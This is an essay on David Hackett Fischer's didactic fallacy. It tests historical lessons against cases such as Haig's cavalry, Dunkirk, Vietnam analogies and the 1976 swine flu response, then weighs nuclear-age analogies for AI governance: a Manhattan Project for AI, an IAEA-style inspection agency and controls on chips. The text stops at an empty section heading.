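# David Hackett Fischer's didactic fallacy and the use of historical lessons in AI strategy

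## What is the didactic fallacy?

The didactic fallacy is the error of taking a specific rule from a past event and applying it literally as policy, without regard for what has changed since. The American historian David Hackett Fischer named it in 1970 and drew his examples from war and politics. The fallacy is relevant to AI strategy because nobody has managed the arrival of advanced AI before. People who plan for it often reason from older technologies, especially nuclear weapons and the machines of the industrial revolution, and they have to decide how much of that experience still applies.

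The term appears in *Historians' Fallacies* (Fischer, 1970), which Fischer wrote while teaching at Brandeis University. He believed that historians follow a logic of their own that they have never written down. He thought every direct attempt to state that logic had failed, so he studied historians' errors, which are easier to see than their successes. He collected errors from the work of respected historians and looked for the false assumptions and procedures they had in common. By a fallacy he means "a way of falling into error" rather than the mistaken conclusion itself, and the reasoning often starts from true facts. For example, a general can know every detail of an old campaign and still draw the wrong lesson from it. An early notice in Kirkus Reviews (1969) counted 136 fallacies in the book and found the examples generally accurate but the positive rules rather commonplace.

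### The definition and what it demands

Fischer defines the didactic fallacy as drawing specific "lessons" from the past and using them "literally as policies to present problems", without accounting for intervening changes. He mentions several forms. Some people try to purify the present by reviving an old creed or code. Others try to repeat a past political success by returning to the programme of the politician who achieved it. Still others apply conclusions from one problem to another that may be very different and distant in time and place. Fischer does not sort his examples under these forms, and none clearly shows a leader returning to a successful predecessor's programme. Several show a leader trying hard to avoid a predecessor's failure.

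Anyone who alleges the didactic fallacy has to show that a particular feature of the situation changed and that the lesson had worked because of that feature. If any change were enough, the definition would condemn every use of the past, because something always changes between two dates. British soldiers wore red at Waterloo and khaki in 1914, but no rule about cavalry charges depended on the colour of their uniforms. Such rules did depend on how far and how fast an infantryman could shoot, which had also changed.

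Fischer does not state this burden of proof in his pages on the didactic fallacy, but a discussion shortly before them supports it. There he describes two opposite errors, the fallacy of presumptive continuity and the fallacy of presumptive change. He thought of them while reading the sociologist Barrington Moore, who had complained that social scientists treat continuity as natural and think only change needs explaining. Moore argued that each generation has to rebuild its institutions and values, often with a good deal of force. Fischer agreed that some scholars assumed inertia, but he wondered whether Moore had assumed change, and he called the two assumptions equally indefensible. By the same reasoning, a planner who says "it worked last time" and a critic who answers "this time is different" both need evidence about whether the relevant conditions have lasted.

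### Haig, Hitler and Hoover

Fischer's first example is Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who commanded the British armies in France and Belgium for most of the First World War. Fischer holds Haig centrally responsible for the slaughter at Passchendaele in 1917 and argues that his mistakes came from learning, not ignorance. As evidence, Fischer cites a passage by J. F. C. Fuller, a military writer who had been a leading advocate of the tank. Fuller wrote that Haig had studied war but lacked the imagination to see that the tactics of the past were "as dead as mutton". According to Fuller, Haig believed that the role of cavalry would keep increasing and that bullets had "little stopping power against the horse".

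The lesson here is that mounted troops who charge at the right moment can decide a battle. Fuller names no past case, but the source is clear enough from Haig's *Cavalry Studies* (1907), which grew out of exercises that Haig ran for officers in India. He based several of them on Napoleon's campaigns of 1805 and 1809. The lesson no longer held because of the firepower of magazine rifles, machine guns and modern artillery, with barbed wire to hold attackers in front of them.

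In *Doctrine and Reform in the British Cavalry 1880-1918*, Stephen Badsey (2008) rejects the common view that cavalry officers clung to the horse because of prestige and stupidity. He argues that they seriously tried to learn from history, but that both European and colonial wars gave ambiguous or disputed evidence about what cavalry could still do. After the Boer War of 1899–1902, the army responded to the new weapons by replacing the cavalry's short carbine with a longer-range rifle and teaching the men to fight on foot. Badsey (2007) discusses this reform in *The Boer War 1899 - 1902 and British Cavalry Doctrine*. Most historians have held that outsiders forced it on reactionary officers, but Badsey thinks this view rests on a partisan reading of the war.

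In *Haig and the Cavalry*, Bob Bushaway (2015) goes further and gives Haig much of the credit. He says Haig studied the American Civil War at the Staff College, followed French and German manoeuvres, and helped to train a cavalry that could ride, scout and shoot accurately on foot. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, three British cavalry divisions lost 3,065 men in about six weeks, with no prospect of mounted action. Bushaway's defence is a little too generous, since Haig also insists in *Cavalry Studies* that great successes go to cavalry trained to charge home.

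Haig's own text raises a different problem for Fischer. The remark about stopping power concerns the new small-bore rifle, and it is one of four reasons Haig gave for expecting more from cavalry. All four are changes in warfare. He argued, for instance, that longer ranges made speed more valuable because a fast-moving force spends less time under fire. Haig considered the intervening changes and misjudged what they meant, which is a serious error in a commander but hardly a failure to regard them. A belief in cavalry also explains little about Passchendaele, which was overwhelmingly a battle of infantry and artillery.

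The second example is the German halt before Dunkirk. In May 1940 German tanks broke through to the Channel and turned north to trap the British and French armies in Belgium. On 23 May, when the tanks were closer to Dunkirk than most of the British force was, they were ordered to stop, and they did not move again until 26 May. The Allies used the pause to build a defensive line, and ships evacuated 338,226 men. Fischer borrows his explanation from Chester Wilmot, a historian of the war, who thought Hitler was determined not to repeat 1914, when the German commander Helmuth von Moltke was stopped on the Marne through what Wilmot called excessive concern about the British on his flank. On this account, the lesson was to keep the main force for the drive on France and not let the British distract it. Fischer does not say what had changed since 1914, but it is easy to see. The British had been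 free to attack then, but in 1940 they were nearly surrounded with the sea behind them, so closing the trap was worth more than hurrying south.

This explanation has not held up well. Defence-in-Depth's *The Dunkirk Evacuation and the German Halt Order* (2016), an article on a research blog of King's College London, explains the halt without mentioning 1914. Many senior German officers had worried from the start that the tanks would outrun their infantry and supplies, and a small British counter-attack near Arras on 21 May seemed to confirm their fears. The tanks needed repair, the ground was poor for them, and another army group and the air force were ready to finish the battle. On this account, the halt is puzzling only in hindsight, because no one at the time expected a large evacuation. Even the British Admiralty hoped to rescue 45,000 men at best.

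Other explanations put more weight on Hitler. An interview in the Star Tribune's *Why did the Germans hold off at Dunkirk?* presents his order of 24 May confirming the halt as an attempt to regain control over commanders who were making major decisions without him. General Erich von Manstein, quoted in The New York Review of Books, reported several reasons, including a wish to save the tanks for the second stage of the campaign. That reason fits the part of Wilmot's story about the drive south, but the rest of his story fits the evidence poorly. Wilmot's Hitler halted because he refused to let worry about the British flank govern him, whereas after Arras German officers wanted to halt partly because they were worried about the flanks. If memories of the first war played a part, they may have been memories of terrain. Hitler had served in Flanders and knew its marshes, which were still there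 in 1940.

Fischer's example from economic policy is Herbert Hoover, the American president when the Great Depression began. He relies on the historian Herbert Feis, who described Hoover as a humane man unable to accept that conditions required him to depart from principles he thought essential to American greatness and freedom. Feis supposed that Hoover's policies might have ended a depression in the 1870s or 1880s, but not the one after 1929. So the lesson is that a country recovers if its government holds to established principles, and the past case is the slumps of the late nineteenth century.

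Neither Feis nor Fischer says in the passage what had changed by 1930. Fischer comes closest in a remark about another conservative, where he mentions great demographic, technological, social and cultural changes, but a list that broad would count against almost any policy that had been used before. A critic could point out more specifically that by 1930 most Americans lived in towns, where a worker who lost a wage often had no farm to fall back on. But the critic would still have to show that earlier recoveries had depended on those farms. Feis's claim about the 1870s is also a conjecture. The accusation against Hoover may well be right, but Fischer does not prove it.

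Fischer gives four more brief examples. General George Patton prepared for the invasion of France by reading a history of the Norman Conquest to find out which roads William the Conqueror had used. Fischer thought Franklin Roosevelt was dangerously preoccupied during the Second World War with Woodrow Wilson's failures in the First. Winston Churchill remarked in 1943 that Oliver Cromwell had feared Spain so much that he missed the rise of France, and Fischer notes that critics increasingly thought Churchill himself was too obsessed with Russia. Senator Barry Goldwater wanted to revive principles that had served nineteenth-century America.

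Patton, unlike the others, gave a specific reason for thinking that his lesson still held. He wrote in his diary that medieval roads had to run over ground that was always passable, so they would still help an army get round demolitions. A critic might answer that ground fit for horses will not always carry tanks. Fischer instead jokes about hedgerows, and concedes that Patton seems never to have had the chance to apply the idea closely.

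### Too much memory, or too little

Fischer meant his examples to correct a more famous warning, the philosopher George Santayana's line that "those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it". Fischer complains that pundits are forever misquoting Santayana. He accepts that some people may have suffered from forgetting the past, but thinks more have probably suffered from the opposite error. He prefers a line that he attributes to the French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville: "One is apt to perish in politics from too much memory."

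The two sayings are compatible, since a government can forget one war while brooding over another. Fischer's claim is about which danger is greater, and his evidence cannot settle that. He openly set out to collect errors, which left out leaders who applied an old lesson literally and did well, and he made no matching list of disasters that came from forgetting. Comparing the two dangers would require a set of decisions chosen without regard to how they ended. He also took several of his verdicts from a single earlier writer each, and the cases of Haig and Dunkirk show how much a verdict can depend on the choice of source.

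Even so, few professional historians trust historical lessons, according to Klas-Göran Karlsson's *Lessons of History* (2021), while economists, politicians and social scientists still value them. Karlsson traces the distrust partly to scholarly standards and partly to the frequent use of lessons for ideological ends. But he also points out that historians who compare events from different periods, or put present questions to the past, are already moving towards lessons, whatever they call them. He would rather make lessons meet scholarly requirements than give them up.

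### What Fischer would put in their place

Fischer thinks history is useful, and he expressly declines to endorse Hegel's maxim that nobody ever learns anything from it. He thinks studying the past can give people a wider view of the context in which they make a decision. For example, he thinks nobody can understand race relations in the United States without knowing how they developed. He also thinks history can help people understand themselves and others. But he puts most weight on history as training in reasoning about past events. Jurors do this kind of reasoning when they weigh a disputed fact, as do doctors compiling a case history and householders trying to remember whether they paid the rent, and they can do it well or badly.

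Edward Ross Dickinson (2025) makes a similar argument in *Introduction*, which opens a book on what the study of history teaches. He separates the question "how do I solve this problem?" from the questions of what kind of problem it is and how one came to have it, and he thinks history as a discipline is much better at answering the last two. This helps to explain why historians and officials so often disappoint each other, because an official who has to decide soon usually wants an answer to the first.

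Fischer does offer such an official something more definite, which he calls theoretical knowledge of an "if, then" sort. A didactic lesson is a bare instruction, such as "hold to sound principles and the slump will pass." A conditional claim also states the circumstances, for example that if most households can feed themselves while trade recovers, a government that holds back may see the slump pass. This claim can be tested against many past slumps, and a reader can see what to check in the present one. Fischer's own example is to ask under what conditions stability, freedom and equality have tended to exist together.

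Fischer is equally hopeful about the study of trends. He suggests that historians should help with forecasting, and elsewhere in the book he recommends extrapolated trends and tested conditional statements over analogy as ways of knowing the future. In his conclusion he cites the British physicist John Cockcroft and reports a forecast that can now be checked, that "responsible and informed observers" expected as many as 48 nations to possess nuclear weapons by the 1990s. He warns that the probability of their use would grow faster than the number of arsenals.

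At the end of the 1990s eight states had such weapons, counting Israel, which has never declared its own. North Korea later became the ninth. Fischer was repeating the estimate, not calculating it, and the words "as many as" and "may" made it an upper limit, but that limit was six times the outcome. He doesn't explain how Cockcroft reached the figure. If Cockcroft assumed that states able to build a bomb would do so, he was presuming continuity while conditions were changing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries renounced nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970, the year the book appeared. Warnings like this one may even have helped prevent the outcome they predicted. A forecaster who extends a trend has to show that its causes will last, just as Hoover's defenders would have to do for a rule from the 1870s.

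## How can a sound lesson be told from a false one?

Most lessons of history reach policymakers as analogies. Someone notices that a present problem resembles a past one and infers that what happened then will happen again. In his chapter on analogies in *Historians' Fallacies*, Fischer gives a test that is missing from his discussion of the didactic fallacy. If A and B share feature X, and A also has feature Y, to argue by analogy is to infer that B has Y too. Fischer's rule of relevance allows this inference only if X and Y are related.

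He illustrates the rule with a rubber ball and an apple that are both red, round, smooth and shiny. The apple is good to eat, but it would be absurd to infer that the ball is too. The apple also looks pretty in a Christmas stocking, and it is reasonable to infer that the ball would too, because colour and shine are what make the apple pretty. Two situations therefore need to be similar in whatever produced the result, rather than similar in general.

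An analogy infers that two cases that share X also share Y, and Fischer thinks it can never prove this by itself. Proof requires either evidence that Y is present in both cases or a sound argument that Y goes with X. Galileo is supposed to have noticed that a lamp swinging in Pisa cathedral behaved like a pendulum, and then to have tested this by timing the lamp against his pulse. Statesmen can rarely run an experiment on the spot, but they can look up other cases that had X and count how often Y followed, which turns the analogy into one of the "if, then" claims that Fischer prefers.

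### Munich, Greece and Vietnam

American officials who defended the war in Vietnam often invoked the Munich conference of 1938, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He occupied Prague six months later and invaded Poland in September 1939. The lesson was that concessions to an aggressor bring more aggression. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* (2025) describes commentators still citing Munich when President Donald Trump proposed that Ukraine give up territory for peace, and points out that people who make the comparison are sometimes right.

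The historian Arno Mayer attacked the Vietnam version of the Munich lesson in *The Nation* in 1968. He listed differences between the Vietcong and the Sudeten Germans, between the governments in Prague and Saigon, and between the aims of Nazi Germany and Communist China. He also doubted that Hitler would have changed his plans much if the British and French had stood firm, so the lesson might not hold even for 1938. Mayer proposed comparing Vietnam instead with the Greek civil war of the late 1940s. He likened the Vietcong to the Greek guerrillas, Mao to a cautious Stalin, and Ho Chi Minh to Tito, the Yugoslav leader who had helped the guerrillas. He argued that American policy had failed to bring orderly reform to Greece and implied that it would fail in Vietnam too.

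Fischer thought Mayer was right to protest against the Munich analogy, but that the Greek analogy he offered instead was worse. Mayer conceded that Greece and Vietnam differed but never said how, and Fischer accused him of treating a resemblance as an identity, as his opponents had. Fischer accepted that many particular lessons might apply to Vietnam "in many limited and special ways", as long as people accounted for what had changed since. He objected to using any single past case as a short cut to a solution.

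Fischer's list of differences includes that Vietnam's political culture was far removed from Greece's and that the British presence in Greece was unlike French rule in Indochina, but he doesn't explain why either would change the outcome. One difference he lists clearly does matter, which is that Ho's interest in South Vietnam was very different from Tito's in Greece. Tito closed his border to the Greek guerrillas in 1949, after quarrelling with Stalin, and they collapsed within months. Hanoi was fighting to unify its own country and kept its supply routes open. An official who hoped to repeat the American success in Greece needed to know this more than anything about political culture.

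The same test can be applied to the Munich analogy. Concessions failed in 1938 because Hitler wanted far more than the Sudetenland, so the comparison depended on what Hanoi and Beijing wanted beyond South Vietnam. After 1975 communists also ruled Laos and Cambodia, but Thailand and Malaysia did not fall, and by 1979 Vietnam had fought both communist Cambodia and China. This counts against the Munich lesson, but not conclusively, because the American war may have given the region's non-communist countries time to grow stronger, as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister at the time, believed.

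### A method for officials

Ernest May, a Harvard historian, thought this kind of carelessness was normal. In *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) he argued that beliefs about history often influence the makers of foreign policy, who usually use history badly. They seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. In one of his cases, American military planners had judged South Korea to be of little strategic value, but President Harry Truman reversed that policy within days of the North's invasion in June 1950. Truman told Congress that appeasement leads only to further aggression, and called this the lesson of the 1930s, in a speech that Ghilani, Luminet and Klein quote in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (2022). May criticized how Truman and his advisers reached the decision, which may still have been right, since South Korea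 survived.

May also believed that officials could do better, and he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, taught a course at Harvard on how. Their book *Thinking in Time* (1986) sets out a series of short exercises for busy people. An official first writes down what is known, unclear and merely presumed about the present situation. Then, for every past case that anyone mentions, the official lists how it resembles the present and how it differs. Neustadt and May meant this mainly as a defence against accepting an attractive analogy too quickly.

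Next, the official traces the history of the issue itself. Neustadt and May borrowed a rule from Avram Goldberg, a supermarket executive who preferred to ask his managers "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?" The official draws a timeline back to the start of the story, marks the main changes, and asks the journalist's questions of when, what, where, who, how and why. Finally, the official tests the presumptions behind the favoured option by asking colleagues what odds they would give and what new evidence would change their minds.

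### Swine flu in 1976

The last question comes from the American response to an outbreak of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. A recruit died there on 4 February 1976, and laboratories found that he had carried a virus normally seen in pigs. Scientists believed that a related virus had caused the 1918–19 pandemic. In a memorandum on 13 March, David Sencer, the director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population and noted that the earlier pandemic had killed 450,000 Americans. Two days later the health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget director that projections showed the virus would kill one million Americans in 1976. On 24 March President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman and child in the United States".

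Under Neustadt and May's first exercise, few facts counted as known. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos et al., 2006) reports that the virus made 13 soldiers severely ill, infected up to 230, and was last detected on 9 February. By mid-March nobody had found it spreading anywhere else. It was unclear whether it would return in the autumn and how dangerous it would be if it did. Mathews presumed that it would return and would kill as the 1918 virus had. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg reported that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2 and 20 per cent, odds that Ford did not hear.

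The second exercise produces a list like the one below. The last column applies Fischer's rule by showing what each feature can help predict.

| Feature | 1918 | March 1976 | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Thought to be a swine type | Related swine type | How many people lack immunity |
| Spread | Many army camps, then Europe | One army base | Whether a pandemic has begun |
| Bacterial pneumonia after flu | No effective drugs | Antibiotics | How many patients die |
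| Vaccine | None that worked | Ready in months | How many people fall ill |
| Travel | Crowded wartime troopships | Peacetime, but with jet aircraft | How fast the virus moves |

The first row lists the likeness that frightened people most. The new virus's kinship with the 1918 virus was good reason to think that most Americans under 50 had no immunity, but little reason to expect the death rate of 1918, because nobody then knew what had made the 1918 virus so deadly. Mathews's forecast broke the rule of relevance by treating that kinship as evidence of how many people would die.

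A review of the issue's history would have included two milder pandemics, in 1957 and 1968. Both times the vaccine arrived too late to do much good, which helps explain why Sencer wanted to start early. The most useful question came from Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee that advised Sencer. On 10 March he asked what evidence would lead the others to make and store the vaccine without giving it to everyone. One possible answer was an uneventful winter in the southern hemisphere, which would have ended before American vaccinations began on 1 October.

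The pandemic never came. More than 40 million people had been vaccinated by 16 December, when the government suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis. Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues (1979) estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations. Sencer and his colleague J. Donald Millar still defended the decision in 2006, arguing that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. Their argument was reasonable for making the vaccine early, since production took months. Stockpiling the vaccine also carried a risk, because influenza might have spread faster than clinics could give out the doses. Neustadt and May's exercises do not settle whether to vaccinate at once or stockpile, but they separate that choice from the question of whether 1918 was about to repeat itself.

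The case is not a fair test of the method, though. Neustadt had studied the affair years before he and May published their exercises, and they took one of those exercises directly from it, so their method should do well on this case even if it would do poorly on others.

### Which differences matter?

A critic could also object that a list of differences is easy to write and doesn't show which of them matter. Vietnam again provides an example. In October 1964 George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, sent his colleagues a long memorandum against escalation, explaining why South Vietnam was not Korea. In Korea, for example, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate and against an open invasion instead of a slow infiltration. In June 1965 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote a memorandum on whether France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954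 was a useful analogy. He too found important differences, including that the French public had been divided over an unpopular colonial war, while most Americans supported theirs.

Each man had listed differences carefully, but had chosen the comparison he wanted to weaken. The rule of relevance helps somewhat here. Ball's point about infiltration was strong because the Americans had held South Korea along a front line, and Vietnam had none. Bundy was right about American opinion in 1965, but his argument depended on that opinion lasting through a long war, and by August 1968 more than half of Americans told Gallup that sending troops had been a mistake. A similarity or difference can be temporary, so an official should also ask how long it will probably last.

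### What the experiments found

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich showed how easily people break the rule of relevance. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 42 political science students to advise on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with trivial reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with reminders of the Vietnam War, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the wartime secretary of state. The students reminded of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, although the reminders had no bearing on what would work. Gilovich also found that 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the description included an irrelevant comparison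 with a professional.

These groups were small, and later work suggests that the effect may be weaker for real events. Ghilani and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,282 people. They tested predictions, whereas Gilovich had tested recommendations, so this was not a replication. In the first two experiments, participants read that either harshness towards Germany at Versailles or softness at Munich had helped to cause the Second World War. They then read a news story in which the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in nuclear talks with Iran. If the lessons carried over, readers of the Munich text should have been more pessimistic about a conciliatory deal. Neither experiment found this overall. The third, on military action against the Islamic State group, found an effect, but the fourth, on Catalan independence, did not.

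Across all four, the average effect was 0.08 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. It was about 0.24 among participants who knew less about the present situation, but one of the two ways of pooling the results left that uncertain too. If the pattern is real, it supports Neustadt and May's advice to start with what is known about the present. But the researchers measured participants' knowledge rather than assigning it, so well-informed participants may also have differed in other ways.

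Neither study tested whether a structured method improves judgement. The closest test is *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), by the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They gave experts short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a quarrel between two countries over a dam, and asked them to pick the outcome from a list. Some experts used only their judgement. Others described as many similar cases as they could, listed the similarities and differences, and scored each case for similarity from 0 to 10. The researchers then ignored these experts' predictions and used the outcome of the highest-scoring case as the forecast.

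Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for unaided experts and 46 per cent for structured analogies. These results count against Fischer's view that prediction by analogy is useless in itself. He argued that nobody can tell a true analogy from a false one until the outcome is known. That is correct for a single prediction, but a researcher can make many predictions by the same method and count how many come true.

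Green and Armstrong's 2004 working version also supports May's complaint about the first analogy that comes to mind. Forecasts were right 38 per cent of the time when an expert offered one analogy and 56 per cent when an expert offered at least two. In 22 cases experts made predictions that contradicted their own analogies, and only 25 per cent of those were right, compared with 45 per cent for the mechanical rule. Neither more years of experience in conflict management nor discussion with colleagues helped.

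The study has serious limits. It covered only eight conflicts, and more than a third of the gain came from one of them, the dam dispute. The structured method did worse in the nurses' dispute. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also moved people who could think of no analogy into the unaided group, so the structured forecasts came only from people who knew of a similar case. They tested the method only as a whole, so the improvement may have come from recalling more cases or from the mechanical rule, with the list of differences contributing little. Predicting what a union will accept also requires a different skill from deciding whether to go to war.

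### Reasons and excuses

No method will help much if leaders choose the policy first and look for a comparison afterwards. E-International Relations' *History, Learning, and International Relations* describes political actors who do this to sell policies they already hold for other reasons. Taylor and Rourke (1995), in *Historical Analogies in the Congressional Foreign Policy Process*, examined how members of the US Congress used Munich and Vietnam in the 1991 debate over war with Iraq. They concluded that the analogies were mostly justifications after the fact and that ideology and party had determined the members' choices.

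The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong reached a different conclusion about Vietnam. For *Analogies at War* (1992), he read declassified records, interviewed former officials, and found that officials used analogies in private as well as in public. He argued that analogies helped them define the situation, judge the stakes, and compare the likely success, morality and danger of each option. He thought the Korean analogy mattered most. It suggested to officials that the United States could save a non-communist South, but also that pushing too hard would bring in China, as it had in 1950. This would explain why President Lyndon Johnson chose gradual escalation in 1965 rather than withdrawal or an all-out attack, whereas a general wish to contain communism is compatible with several of those options.

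Khong's evidence suits the question better than public speeches do, but it has limits. Officials can also use analogies to persuade one another in private, and Johnson had domestic reasons to avoid both a retreat and a wider war. The political scientist Gavan Duffy criticised Khong's book for neglecting larger structural forces. Khong (2002) replied in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* that Duffy had not judged the book by the outcomes it set out to explain. Both findings may be right, since a legislator voting yes or no with a party needs an analogy less than an adviser choosing among several untried plans.

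Leaders can win support for a policy with a good comparison. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. When a president justified a foreign policy with a historical analogy, the share who thought he had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher than when he gave no analogy. Other reasoned arguments, such as expert advice, worked about as well. Neustadt and May's questions can still expose an excuse, but only if someone is in a position to ask them. A leader who has already decided will find it hard to name any evidence that would change the decision.

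Francis Gavin, a historian of nuclear strategy at Johns Hopkins University, puts less weight on procedure. In *Thinking Historically* (2025), he treats history as a practice and a habit of mind more than a stock of lessons. He thinks people learn from it to expect surprises, question their assumptions and understand others on their own terms. This is close to Fischer's hope that history would train people to reason. Such a habit can help before anyone has proposed an analogy to check, though it is much harder to test than a forecasting method. It would still have been useful in March 1976, when Alexander's colleagues did not pursue his question.

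## Do lessons from nuclear weapons apply to AI?

People who plan for advanced AI have drawn different lessons from the nuclear age. Some want to repeat the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Others want international inspectors, controls on computer chips, or a new form of deterrence. Some see a warning in the failure of the first plan for international control in 1946. Each lesson depends on different features of the nuclear case, so showing that AI is unlike a bomb doesn't refute them all.

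### A second Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the first recommendation of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The program would race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The Commission wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and to give their supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*.

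The argument for such a programme is mainly about timing. In its chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission argues that whichever country leads in technologies with first-mover advantages will tip the balance of power. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the United States should expect to be surprised by how advanced China is. He answered the objection that private companies build AI by noting that the Manhattan Project also worked through contracts with industry. DuPont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge.

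However, those contractors had only one customer, and nobody would have built the bomb without the government's money. AI companies have many customers and investors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at less than $50 billion and investment in AI data centres at more than $400 billion. A new programme might still get companies electricity and chips sooner, or protect them better against spies. But these benefits depend on what AI companies lack now, and the bomb project's success is not evidence that a new programme would provide them.

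The history also gives little support to the idea that being first is decisive, since the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only from 1945 to 1949. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that Toby Ord found Soviet spying had undermined the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concluded that rival AI teams would stay close behind even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. An AI lead might last longer if the leading country could use its systems to speed up its own research, but the 1940s offer no evidence on whether it would.

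The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent for Kuiken's advice to expect surprises. It began largely out of fear of a German bomb, and it continued even though Allied investigators had learned by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. The United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed an equivalent for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* reports that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have also argued for an agency on that scale.

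A country declares its nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors compare the records with what they find and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They try to notice in time if a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists why this was possible. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a bomb, and physics largely determines how much of either is dangerous. States have also monopolised the material in weapons programmes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty added a political bargain in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons accepted inspection and received access to peaceful nuclear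 technology, while the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament.

AI resembles nuclear technology in some ways. Both have civilian and military uses, and the most powerful AI systems depend on specialised chips, which, like uranium, are scarce and physical. The table lists the conditions that helped nuclear inspectors and shows whether monitoring chips could recreate them for AI.

| Condition | Nuclear material | AI | Does monitoring chips restore it? |
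|---|---|---|---|
| Something physical to count | Radioactive metal | Software | Partly, though chips are harder to detect |
| A known dangerous amount | Fixed by physics | Depends on data and methods too | No |
| Few places to inspect | Reactors and fuel plants | Many computers can run a model | Yes, for the largest training runs |
| New material for every weapon | Yes | No, a finished model is easy to copy | No |
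| A bargain between states | Inspection in return for technology | None yet | No |

Monitoring would begin with data centres, which are large and use a lot of electricity. Mark Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, suggests that an agreement could require data centres to hand over logs of how their computers were used. Chips might also use cryptography to confirm what kind of work they did without revealing a company's training methods. Hatz describes a study by Mauricio Baker, who thought that AI verification might become no harder than the nuclear problems inspectors have already handled, if governments focused on chips and developed the methods early.

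The lack of a fixed threshold for AI is a serious difficulty. Eight kilograms of plutonium are as dangerous now as they were in 1970, but a fixed amount of computation becomes more dangerous as developers learn to do more with it. Inspectors would have to keep revising the limit, and the parties would have to agree each time. Copying is an even harder problem. A country that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much material as it needs for one, but a company that has trained a model can copy it for almost nothing. Inspectors could use records to find out that a company was training a powerful model, but not to find out who had a copy a year later.

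Even nuclear inspectors missed a good deal. Iraq worked secretly on a bomb in the 1980s while they regularly visited its declared sites.

The IAEA may also be the wrong precedent for people who mainly want to restrain the United States and China, because it did not limit the American and Soviet arsenals. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates the IAEA's checks inside a country from the checks that rivals make on each other under arms-control treaties. Panda and McKeon complain that AI writers often "flow freely between both". A close copy of the IAEA would suit a world in which the leading AI powers had agreed to stop other countries from catching up, which is a very different aim from slowing the leaders down.

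### Controlling chips like uranium

Governments can also withhold chips instead of monitoring them. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, named after President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" programme. Participating countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. Girish Sastry and co-authors, whom Hatz also reviews, argue that chips are a good point of control because they are tangible and only a few companies can supply the most advanced ones.

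Nobody can make the product without the input, so this lesson has a clear mechanism and meets Fischer's rule of relevance as long as powerful AI needs large numbers of advanced chips. But a uranium supplier can help with civilian power and refuse to help with weapons, because fuel for most power reactors contains less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. A chip supplier can't separate the two uses this way, because the same chip can train a medical model or help design a weapon. Withholding chips therefore deprives a country of much more of the civilian benefit than withholding bomb-grade uranium does, which makes O'Keefe's promise to share the benefits essential.

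The control may not last, either. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in 2024 that the United States and its partners led in advanced chips but China was working hard to catch up. It also warned that Chinese users could access computing power abroad through cloud services. Similarly, supply controls delayed the spread of nuclear technology but did not end it, as Pakistan enriched uranium with the help of centrifuge designs stolen from the Netherlands.

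### Deterrence by sabotage

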